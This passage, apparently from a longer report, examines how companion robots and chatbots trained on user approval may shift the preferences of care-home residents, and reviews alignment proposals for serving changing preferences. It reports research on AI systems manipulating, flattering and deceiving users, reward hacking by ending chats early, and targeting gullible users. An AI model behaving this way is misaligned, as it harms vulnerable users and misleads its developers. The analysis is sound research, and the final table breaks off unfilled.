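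*Ethical Concerns of the General Public regarding the Use of Robots* (Ruf, Lehmann and Misoch) reports a survey of 188 people in Switzerland. Fewer than half said they would be concerned about older people being deceived, while 76.5 percent were concerned about reduced human contact.

People can be less worried about deception and still have some concern. The exhibition visitors' most common rating for deception was 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, and many had apparently not thought of the issue until the questionnaire raised it. In the Swiss survey, at least 38 percent shared the concern.

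Neither result is evidence that people with dementia endorse companion robots. The exhibition visitors were 28 years old on average, and most were judging what would be acceptable for somebody else. The Swiss respondents were 66 on average, but nearly all lived in private households, and the researchers did not show them a robot. People can also have no objection to something without judging it to be good. Bradwell and colleagues conclude that ethicists' concerns are unlikely to stop people using these robots, but the robots' popularity would not show that using them is right.

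Public opinion is still relevant. Sparrow and Sparrow themselves propose that older people deliberate together about robots in aged care, as a test of whether using them is ethical. Such a group would hear the arguments, unlike a visitor filling in a form at an exhibition.

Researchers could more usefully ask people in the early stages of dementia whether they would want a robot later on, even if they came to believe it was alive. Participants would first spend time with a robot, a soft toy and a visitor. Anyone who said yes after thinking it over would be making an informed endorsement in advance, and relatives would have more than a guess to go on. Dworkin would give that answer great authority. Dresser would still want staff to watch how the person reacted to the robot later, and to take it away if it frightened her.

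## How AI systems come to shape the preferences they are trained to satisfy

When staff see that a resident dislikes a robot, they can take it away. If the robot can learn, its developers can also use her reactions to make it do more of what she seems to like. But her reactions depend partly on what she expects, and living with the robot may change her expectations. Her approval can therefore rise because the robot has become better company or because she has come to want something else. A change in what a person wants is called an induced preference shift when the system serving them causes it.

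### The feedback loop

Suppose the 82-year-old resident's talking companion learns from its users. The process then runs in a loop:

1. The robot does something, such as reading her the news or remarking that the staff are very busy tonight.
2. She adjusts. Over a few weeks she might learn what the robot does well, grow fond of its voice or stop expecting visits.
3. The company records how she responds, for instance how many stars she gives the robot or how long she talks to it.
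4. The company uses these records to change the robot, which then acts on a resident whose wishes may already have moved.

The company can change the robot by training it or by personalising it. Training alters the underlying model, usually for every user, by making behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Personalisation adapts a finished model to one person. *UPSHIFT* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses a person's past sessions to calculate a direction in which to push the model's internal activity, then applies that push each time the model answers. A resident's reactions could therefore change how her robot behaves without anyone retraining the model.

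Even recording a reaction can affect it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on research showing that people often form their preferences when asked, so their answers depend on the wording and on whether they have to choose, rate or name a price. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. A robot that asks a resident every night whether she enjoyed their chat may help create the opinion it records. Her nightly rating is also more likely to reflect her mood that evening than what she values in the long run.

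### Intended influence, rewarded influence and drift

Developers often intend to influence people. A Dutch team installed a robot called Harvey in older people's homes to promote health, and other robots remind people to take their medicine. In one trial, carers typed in the reminders themselves, so the influence came from the carers' plans rather than the users' ratings. A company could also have a less welcome aim, such as making residents prefer its robot to a telephone call. Its design documents and instructions to engineers would be the best evidence of such an aim.

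Training can also favour influence that nobody planned. Suppose a company's robots occasionally remark that the staff are busy. Residents who hear this expect fewer visits, are more grateful for the robot and give it higher ratings. If the company trains on those ratings, the remark will become more common, even though the robot has no concept of a visit. Engineers could detect this by varying the weight given to ratings in training and checking whether the remark becomes more frequent as the weight increases.

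Drift is a change in preferences that training did nothing to encourage. A resident's preferences may drift because she gets used to the robot's voice, recovers from an illness or loses a friend. The robot can contribute to drift, as in the first example, but it would have had the same effect if nobody had recorded her reactions.

All of these can produce the same rise in ratings. If a company stopped training on ratings, it would no longer reward unplanned influence, but residents' preferences would still drift, and the company could still influence them on purpose.

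### A rating that rises without better care

Suppose the resident's rating of the robot equals 5 plus the quality of its companionship minus the standard she holds it to. Quality and standard both start at 5, so her first rating is 5. The company can follow one of two plans. Plan A improves the robot's conversation, which raises quality to 6. Plan B leaves quality at 5 and lets her standard fall to 2.

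| | Quality | Her standard afterwards | Rating the company records | Rating by the old standard (5) | Rating by the new standard (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Plan B | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

A system that maximises ratings picks Plan B, which scores 8 to Plan A's 6. But Plan A scores higher if the resident judges both plans by the same standard, by 6 to 5 under her old standard and 9 to 8 under her new one. Plan B scores higher only when she judges each plan by the standard it produces. Ordinary ratings are compared this way, because the company never finds out how someone with a standard of 2 would have rated Plan A.

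Her standard could also fall without any action by the robot or its maker. If the home cuts her evening visits and she comes to expect less company, she could rate the robot three points higher.

Someone might defend Plan B by arguing that a resident who expects little and rates her evenings 8 is happier than one who expects more and rates them 6. That would be a good argument if ratings measured happiness and nothing else mattered. The Stoics also recommended lowering expectations, but they advised people to do it themselves, for their own reasons. Here, the company that benefits from lower expectations may be the one lowering them. Even after her standard fell, the resident would rate her evenings higher still if the company improved the robot.

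The example is easy to judge because the resident never comes to want worse companionship. She would always choose quality 6 over quality 5, though her idea of what is good enough has changed. The company could discover its mistake by letting her try both versions and asking which she prefers. But if her ranking of the two had changed as well, the comparison would show only what she prefers now.

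### A model in which the reward can change

Engineers normally model decisions made one after another as a Markov decision process, which leaves out changes in people's preferences. At each step, a system is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number for how good that step was. Engineers look for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps. The reward function, the formula for the reward, stays the same throughout.

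*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable, θ (theta), for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. For the resident, θ represents her standard. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world.

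Before engineers can add up the rewards, they have to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step. The table shows three of the options, where R is the reward and the sum runs over all the steps.

| Whose judgement counts | Total to maximise | Plan it favours for the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | Sum of R under θ at the start | A |
| Hers at each step | Sum of R under θ at that step | B |
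| Hers at the end | Sum of R under θ at the end | B |

Engineers who assume that preferences are fixed choose which total in the table to maximise without realising it, through the way they collect data. Many recommender systems, which select videos, posts or products for people, learn from clicks. Each click reflects what the person wants at that moment, so the system in effect maximises the second total. Language models usually learn from people who compare answers after reading them, which Carroll and colleagues consider closer to the third. In both cases, a system that changes what someone wants also changes how that person scores it, and engineers who assume fixed preferences will treat any higher score as better service.

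Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, and every later one is worth 100. If the system maximises Bob's total reward, scoring each step by his preferences at the time, it breaks even after two steps and gains from the third onwards, so the best policy is to convert him. Once converted, Bob wants the system always to show him this material, although he would previously have wanted it never to do so.

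No policy is best by both Bobs' preferences, and the numbers alone don't determine which of them the system should serve. The numbers would be the same if the story were about physiotherapy that a patient hated at first and then valued, but many people would welcome that influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to make a moral judgement that can't be derived from the formal model.

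The resident's case does not require deciding whether her earlier or later preferences have more authority, because Plan A is better by both of her standards. Maximising her ratings still leads to Plan B, so one can object to training on ratings without settling that question. Always using the earlier preferences is not a simple solution, since it could hold people to opinions they would have outgrown.

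### How far ahead the system plans

A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when it chooses an action. Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon makes a system less likely to influence people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that the horizon affects this likelihood in several ways. A longer version of the resident's example can illustrate them.

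Suppose Plan B takes time to work. For three weeks, the robot spends part of each evening talking down the value of visits. This makes it worse company, so quality is 4, her standard is still 5 and she rates it 4. From the fourth week, quality is back at 5 and her standard has fallen to 2, so she rates it 8. In the tenth week she realises what the robot has been doing, so her standard rises to 6 and her rating falls to 4. Under Plan A, she gives a rating of 6 every week.

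| Planning horizon | Total rating under Plan A | Total rating under Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 18 | 12 |
| 7 weeks | 42 | 44 |
| 13 weeks | 78 | 76 |

With a three-week horizon, the system chooses Plan A because Plan B's benefits come too late to count. With a seven-week horizon, it chooses Plan B because the higher ratings make up for the early losses. With a thirteen-week horizon, the resident's eventual reaction also counts, and the system chooses Plan A again.

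If she never caught on, Plan B would keep earning 8 a week against Plan A's 6, and it would be the better plan over every longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple model in which influence changes a person's preferences once and permanently. If the average reward a system can earn after the change is higher than the best it could earn without influencing the person, influence is the best policy over any sufficiently long horizon.

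Short horizons also have dangers. Clickbait gets people's attention immediately but loses their trust later, so a system optimized only for the next step will recommend it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A chatbot could likewise earn approval for a single answer by flattering the person who rates it.

### Evidence from simulations

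Researchers studied this problem in recommender systems before chatbots were common. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of users whose tastes shifted in response to what they saw. A system trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to maximise long-term engagement drove the simulated users' tastes towards a single point. A system that considered only the next click did the same, but less strongly.

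The researchers also scored each system by how far it pushed users' tastes away from changes the researchers considered safe, such as those that would have happened without a recommender. The long-term system scored 35 percent worse than the one that looked only one click ahead. As with Plan B, the problem would not show up in the usual figures, because a system that overwrote someone's preferences would still seem to do well as long as that person stayed engaged. But the researchers had built the simulated users so that their tastes would shift. The result shows what training can exploit if real people's tastes shift in the same way. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

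Language models have learned to exploit simulated users in more elaborate ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) had one AI model play the users and give another a thumbs up or down, then repeatedly trained the second model on those ratings. At first, it behaved almost entirely well. In one setting, where its ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

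In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which reinforced the model's omissions. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, because they decided in advance that harmful choices would lead to higher ratings.

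Their most worrying result for care homes came from a therapy-like setting. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98 percent sound advice. This could easily go unnoticed in average ratings or a spot check of ordinary conversations. If real systems behaved this way, a company could learn little from tests on healthy adults about how its robot treats a confused resident.

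A personal assistant might also keep someone's values from changing, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person's values as a point that moves with experience and social contact. In the model, the assistant continually estimates those values from the past, and its advice pulls the person towards that estimate.

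Suppose the resident's wish for company stood at 2 on a ten-point scale while she was ill. It has since recovered to 3.2, and a level of 8 would now suit her circumstances. If she moves a fifth of the remaining distance each week, she gains 0.96 points in the next week. But the robot's estimate is still 2. If its advice pulls her three-tenths of the way back to that estimate, she loses 0.36 of those points, leaving a net gain of 0.60. In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their values, so the two can stay in agreement even as both move away from what would now suit the person. The researchers chose the strength of each effect in the model's equations and did not measure the size of the pull in real users.

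### Evidence from deployed chatbots

Companies have trained chatbots on real users' approval and observed how the chatbots changed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to its messages. The researchers trained one model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for the assistant, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared versions of the assistant in a live test with at least a million user prompts per version.

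| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so the 28 percent rise only took them from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The assistant became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also said goodbye more often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the high-weight version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success.

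Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. The live test showed that training on approval changed the assistant, but it did not measure whether the assistant changed what people wanted.

OpenAI had a similar experience on a larger scale in late April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

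OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy in GPT‑4o to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

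Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company relied on apparent approval, as the managers of the hypothetical care home did with the resident's July remark. OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval can mislead developers about a deployed product. But the company did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a few days of use cannot show whether people's preferences shifted.

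Users also seem to approve of some conversations that could undermine their judgement. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

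In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs also scored above average. People who have not noticed an influence have no reason to give a lower rating because of it. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, and many of these people said they regretted it.

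These ratings would matter most if AI systems learned from them in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts what people will favour and supplies the reward in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of harmful ones. The model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but it did not counteract that preference either.

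### Whether users' preferences change

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that using a chatbot changes what people want. In two of its experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Some people who had originally preferred a human switched to the AI after talking to it.

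The same paper describes a month-long trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters, and separately whether they would choose a human.

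| Topic of conversation | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused most of the difference. The groups had not started out equal, but the researchers allowed for that. A bigger limitation is that the analysis covers fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled. It compares the same people before and after, so dropout can't have created the change, but those who left might have reacted differently. The trial also measured what people said they would choose and did not track whom they turned to afterwards.

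Some of this change looks like learning. In the shorter experiments, people found the AI more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, which is a good reason to choose it again. But those who had asked for a human got another study participant, a stranger they found less supportive than they had hoped. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how an AI compares with a friend or a familiar carer.

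In the month-long trial, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to want an AI afterwards and less likely to want a human. In Meta's test, training on heart reactions made its assistant's tone more positive. Together, these findings make it plausible that training on approval produces a way of responding that makes people want more of it. However, people who confide more also give a chatbot more feelings to validate, so the validation may not have caused the change. Neither study tested whether training favours behaviour because it changes what people want.

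Preferences can also shift when a chatbot does not adapt to anyone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile of the person drawn from a survey, and one knew nothing about the person. Each day, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, and these increases were about the same with all three versions.

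By the end, they were also more likely to agree that it is acceptable to seek care or friendship from a chatbot. Each score rose by a little under half a point. Personalisation did not explain this, and people whose chatbot remembered them ended up slightly less accepting of care from chatbots than people whose chatbot did not. Using a chatbot seems to have gradually made people more accepting, but everyone in the study used one, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice. Acceptance of robots in a care home could grow in the same way, even if the robots never learned anything.

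Kirk and colleagues saw the appeal of warm chatbots fade in their month-long trial, and they conclude that developers who train on short-term preferences, as is typical, will overestimate people's long-term approval of warmth. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones did more to build a relationship with the user, scoring about one point higher per year on a ten-point scale. Training on approval could explain the trend, but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

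Other evidence suggests that people's views about AI are fairly stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI should behave, and 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences. Some may have agreed in order to seem consistent, since they could see their old answer. A person's standards can also change while their general principles stay the same, as would happen if the resident still wanted "good company" but came to mean less by it.

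### Care robots

None of these studies involved a care robot, and they do not establish whether any company trains one on its users' ratings. ARI, the hospital robot in Paris, probably got its higher ratings because of engineers' upgrades, which patients could notice for themselves.

A care robot could still take on the effects of such training through its software. Many talking companions may come to use a large language model, as ARI did. If the supplier has trained that model on the approval of chatbot users, the robot will bring the resulting manner into the care home, even if its maker never records a rating there. The residents would then be living with a machine shaped by the reactions of other people, most of whom could close the app and talk to somebody else.

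A care home that is considering a talking companion robot can ask the manufacturer which reactions the robot records, whether anyone uses them to train or personalise it, and over what period the company judges success. It should also ask who supplies the language model and what feedback it was trained on. If the manufacturer does not know, the home cannot tell whether higher ratings would come from better conversation or lower expectations.

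## What an AI system could serve instead of current preferences

In the rating example, better conversation ranked above lower expectations by both the resident's old and new standards, so nobody had to choose between them. In other cases the two standards will disagree. Suppose a resident judges her weeks by how much human contact she has and how much help she gets from a robot, each scored from 0 to 3. Before she lives with a robot, contact matters twice as much to her as help, but after a few months with one, those weights are reversed.

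The robot's software can steer her towards either of two outcomes. In outcome A, it prompts her family to ring, encourages her to eat lunch with other residents and does little for her itself. In outcome C, it does most things for her, and staff and relatives have fewer reasons to see her.

| | Contact | Help | Old standard (2 × contact + help) | New standard (contact + 2 × help) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
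| Outcome A | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Outcome C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A wins by the old standard and C by the new one. She could give a sensible reason for either. In January she might say that convenience doesn't make up for losing company, and in July that she had never realised how pleasant it is to get things done without waiting for a carer. Adding the two scores doesn't help, because each outcome totals 12.

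Researchers have made several proposals for what an AI system should serve when preferences change like this. They wrote about AI systems in general, so applying their ideas to this resident or a care robot goes beyond what they recommend.

### Eight ways to count changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues model people whose reward functions can change, and compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI system. Each objective specifies which of a person's preferences count. The table applies them to the resident. It assumes that living with the robot changes her standard regardless of how much the robot does, that her standard would have stayed the same without the robot, and that the system can revise its choice every month.

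| Objective | Preferences that count | Choice for the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she had when the robot arrived | A |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | C |
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, added up over the whole period | A, then C |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, ignoring the future | A, then C |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the robot | A |
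| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the robot must not change them | No robot |
| Privileged reward | Those the developers consider correct | A or C |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and the robot must not leave her worse off by any | Depends on her life without the robot |

An advantage of serving only her initial preferences is that the system has no direct reason to change her later ones. But it would then hold her to an opinion she formed before she had tried the robot, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. This can also make someone miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because only his original ambition counts.

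People often judge an experience more accurately in hindsight, which is a reason to serve final preferences. However, this would let a system change someone in any way that the person approves of at the end. Final ratings could also hide what has happened to the resident. Suppose her standard changes only if the robot does most things for her. She would then end up rating either outcome A at 7 by her old standard or outcome C at 7 by her new one. A company looking only at final ratings could not tell a resident with plenty of companionship from one with very little.

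If the system serves the preferences she would have had without the robot, it can still follow changes that have other causes, such as recovering from an illness or making a friend. But it can't serve any preference that only the robot could have taught her. It might also serve an adapted preference, because if the home had cut her visits anyway, she might have stopped wanting them even without the robot. The constrained version is stricter and doesn't let the robot change her preferences at all. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

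With a very short planning horizon, the system serves whatever standard she has at the time. The main argument for this design is that the system cannot plan to change her in order to get higher ratings later. Yet her contact could still fall from 3 to 1 in small steps, each of which she wanted, without her ever comparing the start with the end. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted, and that short-sighted systems are less capable. For example, a robot that planned only a day ahead would be poor at encouraging exercises that take three months to work.

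ParetoUD is their own proposal, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if, by every standard the person could come to hold, its expected total reward is at least as high as it would be if the system did nothing. In symbols, EU<sub>θ</sub>(policy) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every standard θ, where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward by that standard. Among these policies, the system must choose one that cannot be improved by one standard without making it worse by another.

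To apply this to the resident, one has to know what her life would be like without the robot.

| Without the robot | Old standard | New standard | Does A pass? | Does C pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact 3, help 0 | 6 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Contact 1, help 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

If she would otherwise have plenty of company, outcome C fails, because it scores 5 by her old standard and doing nothing would score 6. If she would otherwise be mostly alone, both outcomes pass, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. A care home could therefore make outcome C pass by cutting her visits before the robot arrived. The comparison with doing nothing protects her only if somebody also asks whether the home should have left her with so little company.

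Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. ParetoUD is too cautious, because when a person's possible standards disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only policy that satisfies it. Their simple, invented examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the system knows exactly what a person wants and how that will change. The problem remains even under this assumption, so measuring preferences more accurately would not solve it. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

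### What she would want if she knew more

One response is to judge a preference by how well informed it is, regardless of when it was formed. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss systems that would serve what people would want if they knew more or thought harder. This works well when a preference is based on a mistake. The resident might turn down visits because she believes her daughter finds them a burden, when her daughter actually looks forward to them all week. A system that served her stated preference would help her decline the visits, while one that served her informed preference would encourage her to ask her daughter.

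Information can't settle the case of the two standards, though, because she may be equally well informed in January and July. She may have lived through weeks of both kinds and remember them accurately, yet care about different things in July than she did in January. Tan and colleagues call this genuine value change. It can come from drift, a deliberate decision or adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, and the later preference is no more informed or rational than the earlier one. They also doubt that combining a person's preferences across time would work, because somebody would have to decide how much weight her past, present and future selves deserve.

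Deciding what counts as "informed" also requires a judgement that can't be derived from the preferences. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Full-Stack Alignment* to economists' attempts to correct preferences for ignorance and bias. The resident can't know everything, so someone has to choose what to tell her. She might want to know what the home saved by cutting her visits, or whether other residents became lonelier after a year with the robot. The robot's manufacturer and her daughter would probably choose different facts.

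A person's informed preference is hypothetical until she has the information. If a system acts on an estimate of that preference, neither she nor anyone else can easily check whether the estimate is right. A trial is better evidence, because she can say what she wants after living with and without machine care.

### What a good assistant would do

Tan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with the normative standards for its role rather than with preferences. These are the standards by which people would judge how well anyone in that role behaves. Developers already do this to some extent. The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training are usually asked whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they would like for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard of good assistance.

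Tan and colleagues suggest several features of that standard for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a request and leaves room for them to change, but does not manipulate them. It also considers other people.

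By this standard, the robot should not choose between A and C on the resident's behalf. If it noticed that she had stopped having lunch with her friends, it could tell her so and ask whether she was happy with that, and she might say yes. An advantage of this proposal is that it covers how the robot treats her as well as where she ends up, so a robot could fail her even if it steered her towards the outcome she would have chosen.

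*The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, sets out minimum requirements for relationships between people and AI assistants. The relationship should benefit the user, leave room for personal growth, respect the user's autonomy and show care, which includes a commitment to the user's needs. The paper takes its conditions for valid consent from medical ethics. People must be able to understand the decision, be free from control by others and have the relevant facts. A resident who accepts a robot because staff tell her she will otherwise lose her room has not freely consented, however much she later enjoys it.

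The standards are harder to apply when a robot has several roles. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) argues that how people should design and interact with social AI depends on the relationship it imitates or takes part in. A friend may reasonably ask someone to stay and talk a little longer, but a nurse should not try to make a patient miss the nurse. A companion robot that gives a woman her pills in the morning and asks about her grandchildren at night is partly a nurse and partly a friend. Manzini and colleagues expect general-purpose assistants to blur such roles, for instance when a child learning to code starts confiding in the AI tutor.

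People also have to agree on the standards. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate them, and they mention ways to protect minorities, such as giving more weight to the people harm would affect most directly. In a care home, the parties would include residents, relatives, staff, the owner and the robot's maker. These parties have unequal power, and many residents with advanced dementia could not take part. Without special protection for residents, the others might agree that a good care robot is one that saves time and keeps people quiet.

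### Recording the reasons behind a preference

Edelman and colleagues think AI systems need a better record of what people value to follow such standards reliably. A preference ranking shows that someone chose one thing over another but not why, so it records an addiction and a considered choice the same way. Plain written instructions, such as "be helpful", have too little structure to settle what helpfulness requires in a new situation.

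One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which represent people's values together with their reasons and the connections between them. These models would restrict what counts as a value without dictating what anyone should value. Klingefjord and colleagues have already developed one method, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult choice. The model tries to get past slogans and identify the things people pay attention to when choosing that they value for their own sake.

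A thick model might record that the resident wants visitors because they notice when she is not herself. The system could then recognise that reading her the news, however well, does not give her this. The model could also help to judge whether a change in what she wants is an improvement. On one of the theories that Edelman and colleagues draw on, a new value is an improvement if it corrects a mistake or omission in the old one. If she says in July, "I thought being helped by a machine would make me feel useless, and it doesn't," her new standard corrects a mistake in the old one. If she can say only that she has stopped thinking about visitors, there is no such reason to treat the change as progress.

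This would separate some cases that ratings cannot, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The approach also favours people who can explain themselves. Some residents know whom they want beside them but could never give an interviewer a satisfactory reason. The interviewer may also supply the reasons. Edelman and colleagues warn that systems relying on ordinary text can mistake a suggestion the user merely accepted for something the user values, and a robot interviewing its own user about the value of robots could easily do the same.

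### Capabilities and flourishing

Other proposals are based on how well a person's life is going rather than on her preferences. Edelman and colleagues describe an account by London and Heidari that defines well-being by capabilities, an idea Sen and Nussbaum also use. London and Heidari distinguish trivial assistance from help that advances a person's plans for life. Fetching the resident's newspaper is trivial assistance, but a robot that gets her to choir practice may be helping with something that matters to her.

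By a capability standard, outcome C would be acceptable if she had turned visitors away, but not if nobody else would come. The home needs to know which is the case, but the scores in the table could be the same in both.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Their best argument is that what people prefer and what is good for them often differ. Someone may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to understanding the subject. A system could break no safety rule and still make a person's life a little worse each month. They compare the ideal system to a doctor, who is supposed to promote health, not just follow instructions, though the patient still makes the final decision.

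They would therefore follow people over time to see whether an AI works as a scaffold, which helps them develop, or as a crutch, which makes them dependent. For the resident, a scaffold might be a robot that helps her learn to arrange video calls herself. If she makes fewer calls each month and no longer knows how to ring her sister without it, the robot has become a crutch. This measure needs adjusting for frail people, because an 84-year-old may rely more on a robot as her sight fails, even if she is as independent-minded as before.

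*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that even widely shared and coherent preferences can lead societies into dysfunction. It concludes that AI systems should meet a minimum standard based on the qualities people would, on reflection, want an AI to have, including accuracy, honesty and competence. A robot that met this standard would not tell the resident that her son is sure to visit on Sunday when he has cancelled, even if hearing it would make her rate the evening more highly.

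In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped create. To avoid counting this as a benefit, Ruan measures a system's value by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. By this measure, a companion robot would not add value just by making a resident want more robot company and then supplying it.

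But somebody has to decide what flourishing is. Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories, which define a good life by happiness, by satisfied desires, by a list of things that are good for people, or by the exercise of virtues and abilities. If close relationships are on the list, outcome A looks better. Under a happiness theory, the better outcome is whichever makes the resident happier. Under a desire theory, the answer depends on which of her two standards is used. Laukkonen and colleagues would combine the theories instead of choosing one. But combining them requires weights, and the resident's old and new standards differ in how they weight contact against help.

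To guard against paternalism, they propose that flourishing should be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities choose the goals a system pursues for them. This protects well against a company imposing its own idea of a good old age, but it does not show whether the resident should write her goals in January or July. She could partly solve this by saying in January how the system should treat later changes in her preferences. For example, she might ask it to accept a change of mind about television immediately, but to check with her daughter if she starts refusing all visitors. She would have to be free to revise that instruction too, or the system would again lock in her earlier preferences.

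Ruan accepts that any measure of flourishing depends on moral choices, and argues that people should make these choices explicit before they calculate anything. The choices include who is meant to benefit, what to compare the result with, over what period, and who has the legitimate authority to decide. In a care home, for example, a robot may look successful if the home counts the staff's workload and compares residents with people who have no company, but unsuccessful if it counts only residents' well-being and compares them with people who still have five visits a week.

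### Limiting the influence itself

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose measuring and limiting how AI systems change people's preferences. They think any system used for long enough will influence what its users want, and that this influence can be good for users. They therefore argue that developers should try to improve people's well-being only within limits on the kind and amount of influence. The table describes their five constraints and what each might require of a companion robot.

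| Constraint | What Kanwal and Tran propose | Application to the resident |
|---|---|---|
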